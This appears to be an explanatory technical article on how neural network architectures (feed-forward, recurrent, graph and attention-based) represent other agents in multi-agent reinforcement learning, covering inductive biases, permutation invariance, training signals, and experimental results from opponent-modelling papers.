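# How neural networks represent other agents: feed-forward, recurrent and graph architectures compared

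## What does it mean for a network to represent another agent?

Agent modelling is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with predicting other decision-makers. A self-driving car needs to estimate what the other cars at a junction will do, and a poker program plays better if it can work out its opponent's habits. Psychologists call this ability in people theory of mind. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of an agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, its goal, or the class of behaviour it belongs to ("defensive" or "aggressive", for example).

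The idea is much older than deep learning. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player models the other by counting how often it has chosen each move. A table of counts gives no prediction for a situation that has never come up before. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore turn to neural networks, which can apply what they learned in one situation to similar ones. But a network's information about another agent is harder to read than a table of counts, because it is stored in weights and vectors, and finding out what those vectors contain takes separate experiments.

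### A game of stags and apples

*Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid game small enough to serve as an example throughout. Two agents move around an arena that holds three stags and twelve apples. Each agent is a program that picks one of five actions at every time step: left, right, up, down or stay. Agents are trained to increase a number called reward. Stepping on an apple earns an agent 5, and a stag brings 10, but only if both agents step on it. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. One policy might always head for the nearest apple, and another might head for a stag whenever the other agent is nearby.

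The ego agent is the agent that is learning, and the modelled agent is the other one. Whether the ego agent should walk to a stag depends on what the modelled agent is about to do. In the original game, both agents see the whole arena. If the ego agent instead sees only four cells in every direction, as in a similar foraging game in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021), it acts under partial observability. The modelled agent can then walk out of view, perhaps towards a stag, and the ego agent has to decide based on what it saw earlier.

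Albrecht and colleagues give several reasons for not giving the ego agent its partner's policy directly. The ego agent rarely has access to that policy when it has to act, a policy network has too many weights to serve as input to another network, and the policy changes while the partner is still learning. Designers therefore use an encoder to turn the ego agent's observations into an embedding, a fairly short vector that represents the other agent in the rest of the network. During training, a second network, the decoder, takes the embedding and tries to reproduce what the partner did. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, so the encoder learns to keep the information that helps the decoder. After training, the decoder can be removed, and the policy takes the embedding and the current observation as input. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement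 Learning* (2026) describes this way of conditioning a policy as a popular approach.

In the stag game, a useful embedding would differ between a partner who hunts and a partner who gathers. It might also encode which stag the hunter is walking towards, which can change from moment to moment. If the embedding encodes these things, it learns to do so in training, because nobody assigns meanings to particular numbers in the vector.

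### How different networks process the same scene

A feed-forward network takes the current view as one list of numbers (where the ego agent is, where the partner is, which apples remain) and passes it through a fixed series of layers to an output. It keeps nothing for the next time step, so if the partner stands two cells from a stag, the output is the same whether the partner has just walked towards the stag or away from it. A designer can reduce this problem by including a fixed number of recent views in the input, but the network still has no access to anything earlier.

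A recurrent network carries a hidden state, a vector that it recomputes at each time step from the new view and the previous state. The common variants, the LSTM and the GRU, add learned gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps. When a partner walks past two apples on its way to a stag, the hidden state can retain a trace of that event after the partner disappears from view, depending on how the network was trained.

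A graph network represents every agent, stag and apple as a node with its own attributes, such as position and type, and uses edges to join nodes that may affect one another. For each edge, a small network computes a message, a vector that depends on the sending and receiving nodes. Each node then adds up the messages it receives and updates itself. The same small network serves all the edges, so what it learns about one stag also applies to the other two. Because the messages are summed, their order does not affect the result, a property called permutation invariance. Tacchetti and colleagues drew edges to each agent from everything else on the grid, so the ego agent receives a separate message from its partner and from every stag and apple.

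To update an item, an attention layer uses a learned function to score all the items available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, stack many attention layers, and the items can be anything that a vector can describe. When the items are the agents on the grid, attention works much like message passing in a graph that connects every agent to every other. Attention over time steps serves as memory, and *TransAM* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses it this way on the ego agent's own past observations, actions and rewards. A transformer can also do both. *MDG* (2025), which generates the movements of road users, alternates layers that attend over time within one agent with layers that attend across agents.

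### Three design choices

Labels such as "recurrent" and "graph-based" run together decisions that a designer takes separately, and much confusion in comparisons between networks comes from this.

One design decision is how to combine information about the agents. Concatenation puts it in a single list, with a fixed slot for each agent. Pooling runs every agent through the same encoder and then sums or averages the results, which works for any number of agents but loses some of the information about which agent is acting on which. Message passing keeps that information for longer, because the network computes a result for each pair before summing. The choice matters less with two agents than with ten, although the stags and apples count as entities too.

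Another decision is whether to combine information over time by recurrence, by attention over a stretch of the past, or not at all. This decision is independent of the first. Many real systems are both recurrent and graph-based, so it makes little sense to ask of them whether a "graph network" beats a "recurrent network". The relational forward model of Tacchetti and colleagues, for example, passes the scene through a graph network, then a graph network whose update functions are GRUs, then a third graph network that outputs predictions. Its memory therefore holds relations between entities as well as their states. To find out which part accounted for its performance, they also trained a version without recurrence, a version in which every node was connected only to itself, and a plain LSTM that received all the entities as one list.

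The last design decision is the training signal. A designer can train the encoder to predict the modelled agent's actions, to reconstruct its observations, or to tell agents apart. The designer can also train on reward alone, with no target that involves other agents. The choice affects what the embedding records. For example, if two players in a stag hunt game behave identically except that one always opens with a step to the left, training to tell agents apart favours an embedding that records this difference, while training on reward alone gives no incentive to record it.

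Papoudakis and colleagues compared training signals for recurrent networks in three games. During play, the ego agent always had only its own observations. Their method, LIAM, reconstructs the observations and actions of the modelled agents. It achieved higher returns than a network trained to identify which of ten known policies it faced, or one trained by contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match embeddings that belong together and separate the rest. The policy classifier came close to LIAM's returns in one game, where the partners used clearly different signals, but could not tell the policies apart in the other two. Removing either observations or actions from the reconstruction target also lowered returns in the game where they tested this. The training signal made this much difference even though all the networks were recurrent, so a comparison between two architectures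 is hard to interpret if the training signal also changed.

The list of signals is still growing. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, train a transformer to output a map of where an opponent is heading, using the opponent's actual final position as the label. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that representations in earlier work were meant to imitate a policy and distinguish it from others, and proposes judging them by how well they predict payoffs. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains on the ego agent's future rewards, as a stand-in for the opponent's effect on it. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, use only the task reward.

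| System | How agents enter | How time enters | Training signal for the representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacchetti and colleagues | nodes linked by messages | recurrence | actions of the agents |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | one observation vector | recurrence | observations and actions of the others |
| Wallace and colleagues | one observation vector | attention | observations and actions of the others |
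| Petran and Edelkamp | one stack of grid maps | attention | the opponent's destination |
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | one observation | recurrence | reward alone |

### Explicit and implicit models

Most of the systems in the table have a component designed to model other agents. Albrecht and Stone call this explicit modelling, and contrast it with implicit modelling, in which information about other agents is held only within another structure, such as the ego agent's policy. For example, a recurrent policy that learns the stag game from reward alone may well learn to behave differently with hunters and with gatherers. Its hidden state must then differ between the two, even though no component outputs a prediction about the partner.

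An explicit model is easier to inspect, and a designer can detach it and use it with another planner. An implicit model may exploit connections between predicting and deciding that a separate module would miss. For this reason, Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with a recurrent policy that had no explicit agent model, and LIAM earned higher returns. The baseline may still have learned an implicit model of its partners, but if so, that model was less useful than LIAM's.

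In neural networks, the boundary between a model of the partner and the ego agent's own policy is also less sharp than the terms suggest. When a policy uses an embedding, training the policy on reward normally also updates the encoder that produces the embedding. Albrecht and colleagues point out that a designer who wants the encoder to learn only from reconstruction has to block these updates. LIAM does this. Otherwise, reconstruction and reward both shape the embedding, which becomes partly a description of the partner and partly a piece of the policy.

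### Four ways of judging a representation

The most direct test of an embedding, such as one from an encoder trained on the stag game, is how often the decoder predicts the partner's action correctly. This accuracy depends heavily on the partner and on what the ego agent can see. A partner that never leaves its cell is perfectly predictable, and Papoudakis and colleagues attribute LIAM's lower accuracy in two of their games to the ego agent not always seeing the others. Accuracy also depends on how predictions are scored. Tacchetti and colleagues counted the steps before the prediction for any agent went wrong, which is a much harsher standard than the share of correct guesses.

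Designers usually care most about the reward the ego agent earns with the representation, and accurate predictions do not guarantee a high reward. Wallace and colleagues compared several agent models in four games. Policy Embedding Learning was among the better predictors of other agents' actions but earned the lowest returns in most of the games, while LIAM predicted less accurately and earned much higher returns. Two variants of Wallace and colleagues' own system showed a smaller mismatch. One predicted 72.08% of actions correctly and had a return of −49.93, while the other predicted 61.67% correctly and had a return of −49.37. The difference in return is tiny and reported without error bars, so it does not show that accuracy did harm, but the ten extra points of accuracy did not raise the return.

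In the stag game, if apples lie everywhere, the ego agent does well whether or not it foresees the partner's next step. Petran and Edelkamp found a similar effect in a competitive foraging game. Where food was plentiful and ordinary training already worked, their opponent model added at most 0.23 items of food per game against the opponent used in training. It also gave a well-trained agent little help against an opponent that tracked the agent, because forecasts of that opponent's target mostly reflected the agent's own plans. A policy can also fail to use a forecast at all. When Petran and Edelkamp trained the opponent model and the policy together from scratch, the early forecasts were noise, so the policy network learned to ignore them and did not recover once they could have improved.

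Linear probes directly test what information a representation contains. The experimenter freezes the network, records its activations over many episodes, and trains a linear classifier to read off a property such as whether the partner is a hunter or a gatherer. This is the main way to look for an implicit model, because such a model makes no predictions that can be scored. High accuracy on new episodes indicates that the information is present. Low accuracy is ambiguous, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, because the information may be missing or may exist in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

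A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe found. According to Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, early work largely assumed that it did. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in a transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, the vectors for the objects influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from these vectors, but they no longer affected the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed groups of internal features from a model and found that removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output substantially more than removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe. Similarly, a probe might recover the partner's last known position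 from the ego agent's network even if the agent's policy never acts on it.

One way to test whether an agent uses a representation is to change it and watch the agent's behaviour. Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the opponent forecast during play. On a map with scattered food and a short range of vision, their better-trained agents went from collecting 3.33 items on average to 2.23, fewer than agents that had never had a forecast. On a map with dense food, in the condition where ordinary training struggled, blanking made almost no difference (2.18 against 2.13), and these agents still beat those without an opponent model by about half an item. The module had helped them during training, but they hardly needed it afterwards. Higher reward therefore does not show that an agent uses its model during play. However, blanking also gives the policy an input unlike any in its training, which may explain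 some of the 1.1 items lost on the first map.

The remaining test is performance with new partners. This test is central to ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never trained with. An embedding can separate ten familiar partners perfectly and be useless for an eleventh. Papoudakis and colleagues measured returns against the same fixed policies they had used in training, so their results do not cover new partners. Mon-Williams and colleagues, however, tested with partners their agents had not met. It also matters which part of the system the partner is new to. One opponent in Petran and Edelkamp's evaluation was new to the policy, but the opponent model had already seen that type of player in its preliminary training. The advantage they found against this opponent is evidence that the policy transfers, but it does not establish whether the opponent model would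 too.

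## What does each kind of network assume before it is trained?

Any set of observations fits more than one rule. Suppose a partner has walked to the nearest apple ten times, and that apple was always on the left. The partner may like near apples, or it may like apples on the left. To generalise, a learner has to favour some rules over others before it sees the data, and this preference is its inductive bias.

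*Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes how a network's structure creates an inductive bias. When a network uses the same weights in several places, it treats those places alike, whether or not the data support this. When it has no connection between two inputs, it treats them as unrelated. In a fully connected layer, the building block of a plain feed-forward network, every input can affect every output through its own weight, so the bias is very weak. A recurrent layer applies one learned function at every time step, and a graph network applies one function on every edge and another at every node.

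Battaglia and colleagues grant that when data and computing power are plentiful, it is rational to choose a weak bias, giving up some data efficiency for flexibility. That choice is harder to justify for an agent that meets a partner for only a few episodes, because it has little data about that partner.

### Agents in no particular order

Suppose the ego agent's input lists the other agents one after another. Usually the order of the list means nothing. Write X for the list and π for any reordering of it. A function f is permutation invariant if

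f(πX) = f(X),

so that reordering the input leaves the output as it was. It is permutation equivariant if

f(πX) = πf(X),

so that reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. The ego agent's choice of action should normally be invariant, since its best move stays the same when two entries in the list trade places. A network that predicts the next action of every other agent should be equivariant, because each prediction has to follow the agent it is about. If that network were invariant, swapping agents 2 and 3 in the list would leave each of them with the other's prediction.

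Suppose a network receives the features of five other agents as one concatenated input, with eight features per agent (such as position, speed and type). It has 5 × 8 = 40 inputs, so a first layer of 64 hidden units has 40 × 64 = 2,560 weights, excluding the constant terms. The same five agents can be listed in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each order is a different input to the network. In the worst case, as Battaglia and colleagues note, the network has to learn the answer for each order separately.

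A shared encoder takes one agent at a time, so it has 8 × 64 = 512 weights. The network applies it to each of the five agents and adds up the resulting vectors, and the sum is the same for all 120 orders. Each scene also provides five training examples for the encoder, but only one for each slot of the concatenated network. With ten agents, the concatenated network needs 5,120 weights and its input can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, while the shared encoder still has 512 weights.

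Equivariance forces a network to share weights in this way. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) proves this for a layer that takes one number per agent and returns one number per agent. With five agents, an unrestricted layer has 25 weights. An equivariant layer must compute each agent's output from λ times that agent's own number plus γ times the sum over all the agents, with the same λ and γ for every agent, so its 25 weights take at most two different values.

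Park, Seong and Ko (2025) point out in *SPECTra* that an invariant architecture achieves little unless the ego agent's own features are always in the same place in the input and the designer masks the agents that are out of view.

### What invariance saves

Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) give the clearest result for multi-agent learning in *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They study cooperative games in which the agents are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two changes neither the team's reward nor what happens next. They prove that such a game always has an optimal permutation-invariant policy, so a designer can search only among invariant policies without lowering the best achievable reward.

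The search space also becomes much smaller. With ten agents that can each stand in one of three places, a learner that tracks which agent is where must distinguish 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arrangements, but one that only counts the agents in each place must distinguish 66. For n agents with s possible states and a possible actions each, Li and colleagues show that the search space falls from the order of (s × a)ⁿ to the order of nˢ, provided there are more agents than states, so it grows polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially.

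They also proved that their training method converges to the best policy if the networks are very wide and the number of agents grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of training rounds. The guarantee is for large populations, and "mean-field" refers to replacing the individual agents with their distribution over states. In a two-agent stag game, the ego agent has only one partner, so ignoring the order of partners makes no difference.

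*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) studies kernel methods, an older family of learners that predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. Building in an invariance cuts the number of examples these methods need by a factor that can reach the number of reorderings, which would be 120 for five agents. The full factor appears only with large samples, and the proof requires an exactly invariant target and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Observations of agents in a game are not spread like that, so 120 is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction.

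### What a sum can lose

Summing the agents' encodings makes a network invariant to the order of the agents, but it can also erase differences that matter. For example, the ego agent might be at 0 on a line, with two other agents at +1 and −1 in one scene and both at 0 in another. A linear encoder multiplies each position by a weight w, so the encodings sum to w − w = 0 in the first scene and 0 + 0 = 0 in the second. No later layer can distinguish the two scenes from this sum.

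A nonlinear encoder solves this. If it outputs both x and x², the sums are (0, 2) for the agents at +1 and −1, and (0, 0) for the agents at 0. Zaheer and colleagues proved that this works very generally. Any invariant function of a set has the form

f(X) = ρ(Σ φ(x)),

where φ is the encoder and ρ is whatever the network computes after the sum, as long as the possible elements can be numbered off in a list. For continuous features they could prove it only for sets of a fixed size. There is a practical catch as well. As *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) notes, some of these decompositions are discontinuous everywhere, and neural networks are continuous.

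Relations between agents are harder to compute from a sum of separately encoded agents. Let g(x, y) be a measure of distance, which is zero exactly when x = y. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, observe that no encoder f satisfies g(x, y) = f(x) + f(y). Setting y = x gives 2f(x) = 0 for every x, so f would be zero everywhere, and so would every distance. With two agents, the layers after the sum can still compute the squared distance, since (x − y)² = 2(x² + y²) − (x + y)² and the encoder can supply both sums on the right. With five agents, the same two sums give only the total of the squared distances over all pairs. To identify which two agents are about to meet, the network needs a sum that retains enough detail to recover the individual positions.

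Pairwise messages avoid the detour. Battaglia and colleagues write the update of agent i as

xᵢ′ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

Here g takes both agents as input, so it can compute the distance between them before the sum. It can return 2 for the agents at +1 and −1, and 0 for the two at 0. If g is linear, though, messages can cancel just as encodings do. Battaglia and colleagues illustrate the difference with planets. Averages are enough to find a solar system's centre of mass, but each planet's next position depends on the pull of every other planet. In a stag game with several other agents, counting the hunters is like finding the centre of mass, while predicting which hunter will join which is more like predicting the orbits.

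Encoding agents one by one instead of in pairs can require a much larger network, depending on the size of the team. Zweig and Bruna (2022), in *Exponential Separations in Symmetric Neural Networks*, constructed a function that a network of moderate size can approximate by summing over pairs. A network that encodes the elements one by one needs exponentially many summed features to do the same, and extra depth does not help. The exponent grows with the number of features per element or the square root of the number of elements, whichever is smaller. For five agents the square root is about 2.2, so the bound is weak. By a threshold that Zweig and Bruna quote, 1,286 summed features are enough to approximate any smooth (strictly, analytic) invariant function of five agents with eight features each. For teams of this size, then, any advantage of pairwise messages must come from making functions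 easier to learn.

### Matching the network to the task

Xu and colleagues set out to explain why some networks learn a function more easily than others. They start from the fact that a large enough feed-forward network can represent any function that a graph network can. If the graph network does better on new examples, it must therefore be because it learned the function from less data.

Xu and colleagues call their explanation algorithmic alignment. It starts with a procedure that solves the task, split into steps that a network's n modules can each carry out. If the hardest step takes C examples to learn, the network's alignment value is n × C, and they proved that roughly this many examples are enough to learn the whole task. To find the two agents that are furthest apart, a graph network's message function only has to learn the distance between two agents, because the network already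 applies it to every pair, whereas a feed-forward network has to learn the entire loop over pairs. For the simpler task of adding up the squared differences between all pairs of objects, the bound on the number of examples is larger for the feed-forward network by a factor that grows with the square of the number of objects.

They tested the idea on scenes of treasures, each with a location, a value and a colour, and made sure that every network fitted its training data perfectly.

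| Task | Feed-forward | Summed encodings | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the highest and lowest value | 9% | 96% | high |
| Colours of the two treasures furthest apart | not compared here | 21% | over 90% |

When Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value beforehand, the feed-forward network solved the first task perfectly, because it only had to subtract one entry from another. A designer can similarly sort the other agents by their distance from the ego agent, if distance is what matters. In a third task, a variant of finding the shortest path, graph networks needed at least four rounds of message passing to generalise well.

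The theorem is weaker evidence than these experiments. Its proof assumes that the modules are trained one after another and that each is given the correct intermediate answers, which nobody has in practice. It also compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that the feed-forward network needs the extra examples. In the experiments, whole networks trained only on final answers showed the same pattern. But all the tasks had an exact solution procedure. A human driver, or an agent halfway through training, may not follow a procedure that divides so cleanly into modules.

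### What recurrence assumes

A recurrent network computes its hidden state as hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the current observation. The function f is the same at every step, so if a partner turns towards a stag, the effect on a given hidden state is the same at step 5 as at step 500. Battaglia and colleagues call this temporal invariance and compare it to a physical process whose outcome does not depend on the time of day. This assumption suits a partner with stable habits. If a partner always switches from apples to stags at step 100, the network has to count the steps in its hidden state, unless the designer adds the step number to the input.

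A feed-forward network that receives the last ten views has no such bias. With 40 inputs per view and 64 units in the first layer, it needs 400 × 64 = 25,600 first-layer weights, and it has to learn what a turn means two steps ago separately from what it means three steps ago. A plain recurrent layer with 64 units has 40 × 64 weights for the observation and 64 × 64 for the previous state, for a total of 6,656, however long the episode lasts.

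A recurrent network also assumes that the relevant past fits into a vector of fixed size. Its 64 numbers have to summarize the past whether it is ten steps long or a thousand. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, attributes recurrent networks' difficulty with long texts to this compression. The compression may do little harm when the network represents a partner, if all that matters is that the partner hunts and was last seen near the northern stag.

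Recurrence is a poor way to combine information about several agents, because it imposes an order on agents that have none. Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to add up sets of up to ten digits and tested them on sets of up to a hundred. Networks that summed encodings of the digits generalised much better than LSTMs and GRUs, which read the digits one by one, though addition is the ideal task for a network that sums.

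### Attention as a complete graph

A transformer layer that attends across agents computes a weighted average for each agent i, Σⱼ wᵢⱼVhⱼ, where hⱼ is agent j's current vector, wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and V is a learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then updates agent i's vector. Joshi matches each of these steps to a step in message passing. The term wᵢⱼVhⱼ is the message from j to i, and the graph is complete because every agent sends a message to every agent, including itself. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states the same result as a theorem.

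The graph is complete, but the network learns the weights, so it can nearly remove an edge by pushing its weight close to zero. It needs data to learn which edges to remove. A designer who leaves out an edge from the start assumes that one agent does not directly influence the other. The network then needs less data if the assumption is true, but it cannot learn to restore the edge if the assumption is false, however much data it has.

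Attention is also more restricted than general message passing. Battaglia and colleagues show that the receiver affects only the weight of a message, while its content depends on the sender alone. A general message function could include the distance between the two agents in the message itself. Because the weights add up to one, attention takes an average, so if the ego agent attends only to the others, three identical hunters in the same cell produce exactly the same result as one.

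Attention ignores order unless the input encodes it. Language models add positional encodings, which mark where each word stands in the text, and a designer who wants equivariance across agents has to leave them out. Attention also scores every pair of agents, so the number of scores to compute grows with the square of the number of agents. Park and colleagues reduce this by computing attention only from the ego agent's point of view, which takes six scores instead of 36 when there are six agents.

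### When the assumptions are wrong

Battaglia and colleagues warn that a mismatched bias can hurt performance by constraining the network too much. In multi-agent learning, the most common mismatch arises when agents need distinct roles, and the best-studied version is when those agents share one policy network. Suppose ten agents earn a reward only if a particular five go left and the other five go right. With separate policies, they can succeed every time. If they share a policy and all see the same thing, their best strategy is for each to toss a fair coin, which succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the loss from sharing can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

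One remedy is to add a label to each agent's input. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that labels allow a shared network to converge to optimal policies. However, Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) report in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents with different abilities and goals still interfere with one another's learning when they share a labelled network. Both findings can be true, because a network may be able to represent the right policies but still learn them slowly.

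The same problem affects an encoder that the ego agent applies to every other agent. If a hunter and a gatherer have identical current features, they get identical embeddings. Giving each agent a label separates them, but what the network learns about one label doesn't help with a new agent that has none. A record of each agent's past actions also separates them, and it works for new agents too.

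Influence that is not pairwise can cause a different problem, though many group effects do not. If catching a stag takes three hunters, each agent can add up the messages from those on their way and check whether there are enough. The problem arises when the answer depends on finding the right group. Xu and colleagues tested whether networks could tell if any subset of a list of numbers adds up to zero, and graph networks failed. A network built to examine every subset reached 98% accuracy, but it has to examine 32 subsets for five numbers and more than a million for twenty. Message functions that take three or four agents at a time are a compromise, but Battaglia and colleagues note that a function of all the agents at once is much like a fully connected layer.

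## What do feed-forward networks learn about another agent?

A feed-forward network has no memory, so it can represent a partner's habits only if its input summarises the partner's past behaviour. Early designers chose by hand what the summary included, and later designers trained a network to produce it from recordings of that behaviour.

### Counting what an opponent does

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) extends the deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward the ego agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value. Because these values depend on the opponent, the paper adds another network to represent the opponent.

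In their soccer game, played on a six-by-nine grid, this opponent network received how often the opponent had made each type of move (approaching the ego agent, for example), the opponent's latest move, and how often the ego agent had lost the ball to the opponent. The counts serve as a memory, much as in fictitious play, but the designer has to decide what to count. For future work, He and colleagues suggested that a recurrent network could replace the counts.

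They tried two ways of connecting the networks. Concatenation joins the embedding of the opponent to the embedding of the game state and passes both through further layers. A mixture of experts works as follows:

1. One network turns the current state s into a vector.
2. Each of K smaller networks, the experts, takes this vector and outputs a Q-value for every action.
3. The opponent network turns the statistics into an embedding, and a gating layer turns the embedding into K weights that add up to one.
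4. The final Q-value of each action a is the weighted average of the experts' values:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

In the stag game, suppose expert A values walking to a stag at 8 and walking to an apple at 4, while expert B values them at 1 and 5. If the statistics suggest that the other agent is a hunter, the weights might be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The stag is then worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 and the apple 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the stag is worth 3.1 and the apple 4.7, so the ego agent goes for the apple. Training corrects only the final Q-values, without labelling the experts, and they specialise if doing so reduces the error.

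The formula is modeled on an exact calculation, in which an ego agent that knows its opponent's policy averages the value of its own action over the opponent's possible next moves, weighted by their probability. However, the gate takes only the statistics as input, not the state, so an expert corresponds more naturally to an opponent's strategy than to a single move. With three experts, everything about the opponent that affects the Q-values has to pass through only three weights.

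The soccer opponent chose at random before each game whether to attack or defend. The plain DQN earned an average reward of 0.616, compared with 0.660 for concatenation and 0.675 for the mixture. The gain came from games against the attacker, where the plain DQN earned 0.811 and the other two about 0.87, close to the 0.897 of a DQN trained only against attackers. Against the defender, the plain DQN did slightly better than the other two. If the plain DQN received only the game state, as the description of the baseline suggests, the gain may come from the opponent statistics and not from the separate network that processes them.

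A second game, quiz bowl, allows a cleaner comparison between concatenation and the mixture because both had the same inputs. Players interrupt a question by buzzing as soon as they think they know the answer. The opponents were records of human players, and the statistics included each player's error rate and how early they usually buzzed. With reward as the only training signal, the mixture earned 1.29 points on average, concatenation 1.04 and the plain DQN 0.95. When He and colleagues also trained the opponent network to predict when the opponent would buzz, concatenation rose to 1.34 and the mixture fell to 1.00. The better architecture therefore depended on the training signal. They suggest that concatenation gains from a more informative embedding because it has no built-in division into strategies, whereas the extra labels may not match the division that the mixture's experts have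 already learned.

*BRExIt* (2022) describes a 2018 successor that merged the two networks into one, which computes Q-values using parameters from the part that predicts the opponent.

### Averaging over an episode

A count of lost balls is useless in a game without a ball. Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, proposed an encoder for any game in which someone has recorded the modelled agent's observations and actions. A small feed-forward network f takes the observation oₜ and the action aₜ from one time step and outputs a vector. The embedding of an episode with T steps is the average of these vectors:

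z = (1/T) Σₜ f(oₜ, aₜ).

This network applies the shared encoder from the previous section to time steps instead of agents. It is permutation invariant over time, so shuffling the steps of an episode doesn't change the embedding z. Suppose one partner returns favours, hunting only after the ego agent has helped it with a stag, while another hunts equally often but at random. If the observations don't show the earlier help, both partners can produce the same collection of observation-action pairs and therefore get the same embedding.

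For an agent without memory, averaging removes nothing relevant. Its policy depends only on the current observation, so the probability of its recorded actions is the product of π(aₜ | oₜ) over all steps, which is the same in any order. Grover and colleagues modelled only feed-forward agents of this kind and left agents with memory to future work, so their experiments could not show what information is lost by ignoring order.

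They trained the encoder in two ways at once. For imitation, the encoder embeds one episode, and a policy network uses that embedding to predict the agent's actions in a different episode. An embedding that recorded only the accidents of one game would be little help in the other. For identification, they used a triplet loss, which compares three embeddings: a reference r and a positive example p from the same agent, and a negative example n from another agent. The loss is

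d = (1 + exp(‖r − n‖ − ‖r − p‖))⁻²,

where ‖r − n‖ is the distance between r and n. If p and n are equally far from r, the loss is 0.25. If p is at distance 1 and n at distance 3, it falls to 0.014, and if they trade places it rises to 0.78. Minimising it gathers each agent's episodes together and pushes different agents apart. The full loss is the imitation loss plus λ times the triplet loss, where λ is a small constant.

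In RoboSumo, a wrestling game between simulated four-legged robots, Grover and colleagues trained the encoder on 15 agents and tested it on five new ones. They divided the average distance between embeddings of the same agent by the average distance between embeddings of different agents, so a lower ratio means better separation. The ratio was 0.23 with imitation alone, 0.27 with the triplet loss alone, and 0.21 with both. Imitation therefore separated new agents slightly better than the triplet loss, which trains the encoder directly to separate agents. In a game where a speaker directs a listener to a landmark, the triplet loss did best, but all the ratios for new listeners were above 0.8, meaning that episodes of the same listener were almost as far apart as episodes of different listeners.

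The embeddings also helped ego agents that received them as extra input. In RoboSumo, agents with and without embeddings beat their training opponents almost every time, but those with embeddings won more often against opponents held out from training. Giving the policy a different opponent's embedding lowered its win rate, which is good evidence that the policy used the information. An all-zero vector lowered the win rate more, but unlike another opponent's embedding, it is not a plausible input. An ego agent often cannot compute such an embedding during play, because the encoder needs the opponent's own observations.

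### Recognising an agent and predicting its winnings

In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, Wang, Yang, Prakash and Greenwald compared the averaging encoder with a transformer that processes the steps of a trajectory as a sequence. Their main games were Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting, and Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds. They also ran preliminary tests on a small version of liar's dice and on phantom tic-tac-toe, where players cannot see each other's marks. The agents were policy networks with random weights, 500 for training the encoders and 500 for testing them.

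A linear classifier then had to identify which of the 500 test agents had produced a new trajectory, a task at which random guessing succeeds 0.2% of the time. A linear predictor had to estimate each agent's average payoff against an opponent that plays at random. The table gives the reduction in the predictor's squared error compared with always predicting the mean payoff.

| Game | Agent identified, transformer | Agent identified, averaging | Payoff error cut, transformer | Payoff error cut, averaging |
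|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 47.9% | 25.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% |
| Leduc poker | 57.8% | 38.9% | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| Liar's dice | 89.5% | 76.6% | 56.6% | 67.2% |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 97.5% | 95.8% | 9.0% | 48.5% |

The transformer was better at recognising agents, while the averaging encoder was better at predicting their payoffs. The payoff difference in Leduc poker is weak evidence on its own, since the transformer had the lower error in one of the three runs. But when the task was to predict the payoff between two given agents, the averaging encoder had the lower error in all three runs. It reduced the error by 18.7%, compared with 8.6% for the transformer.

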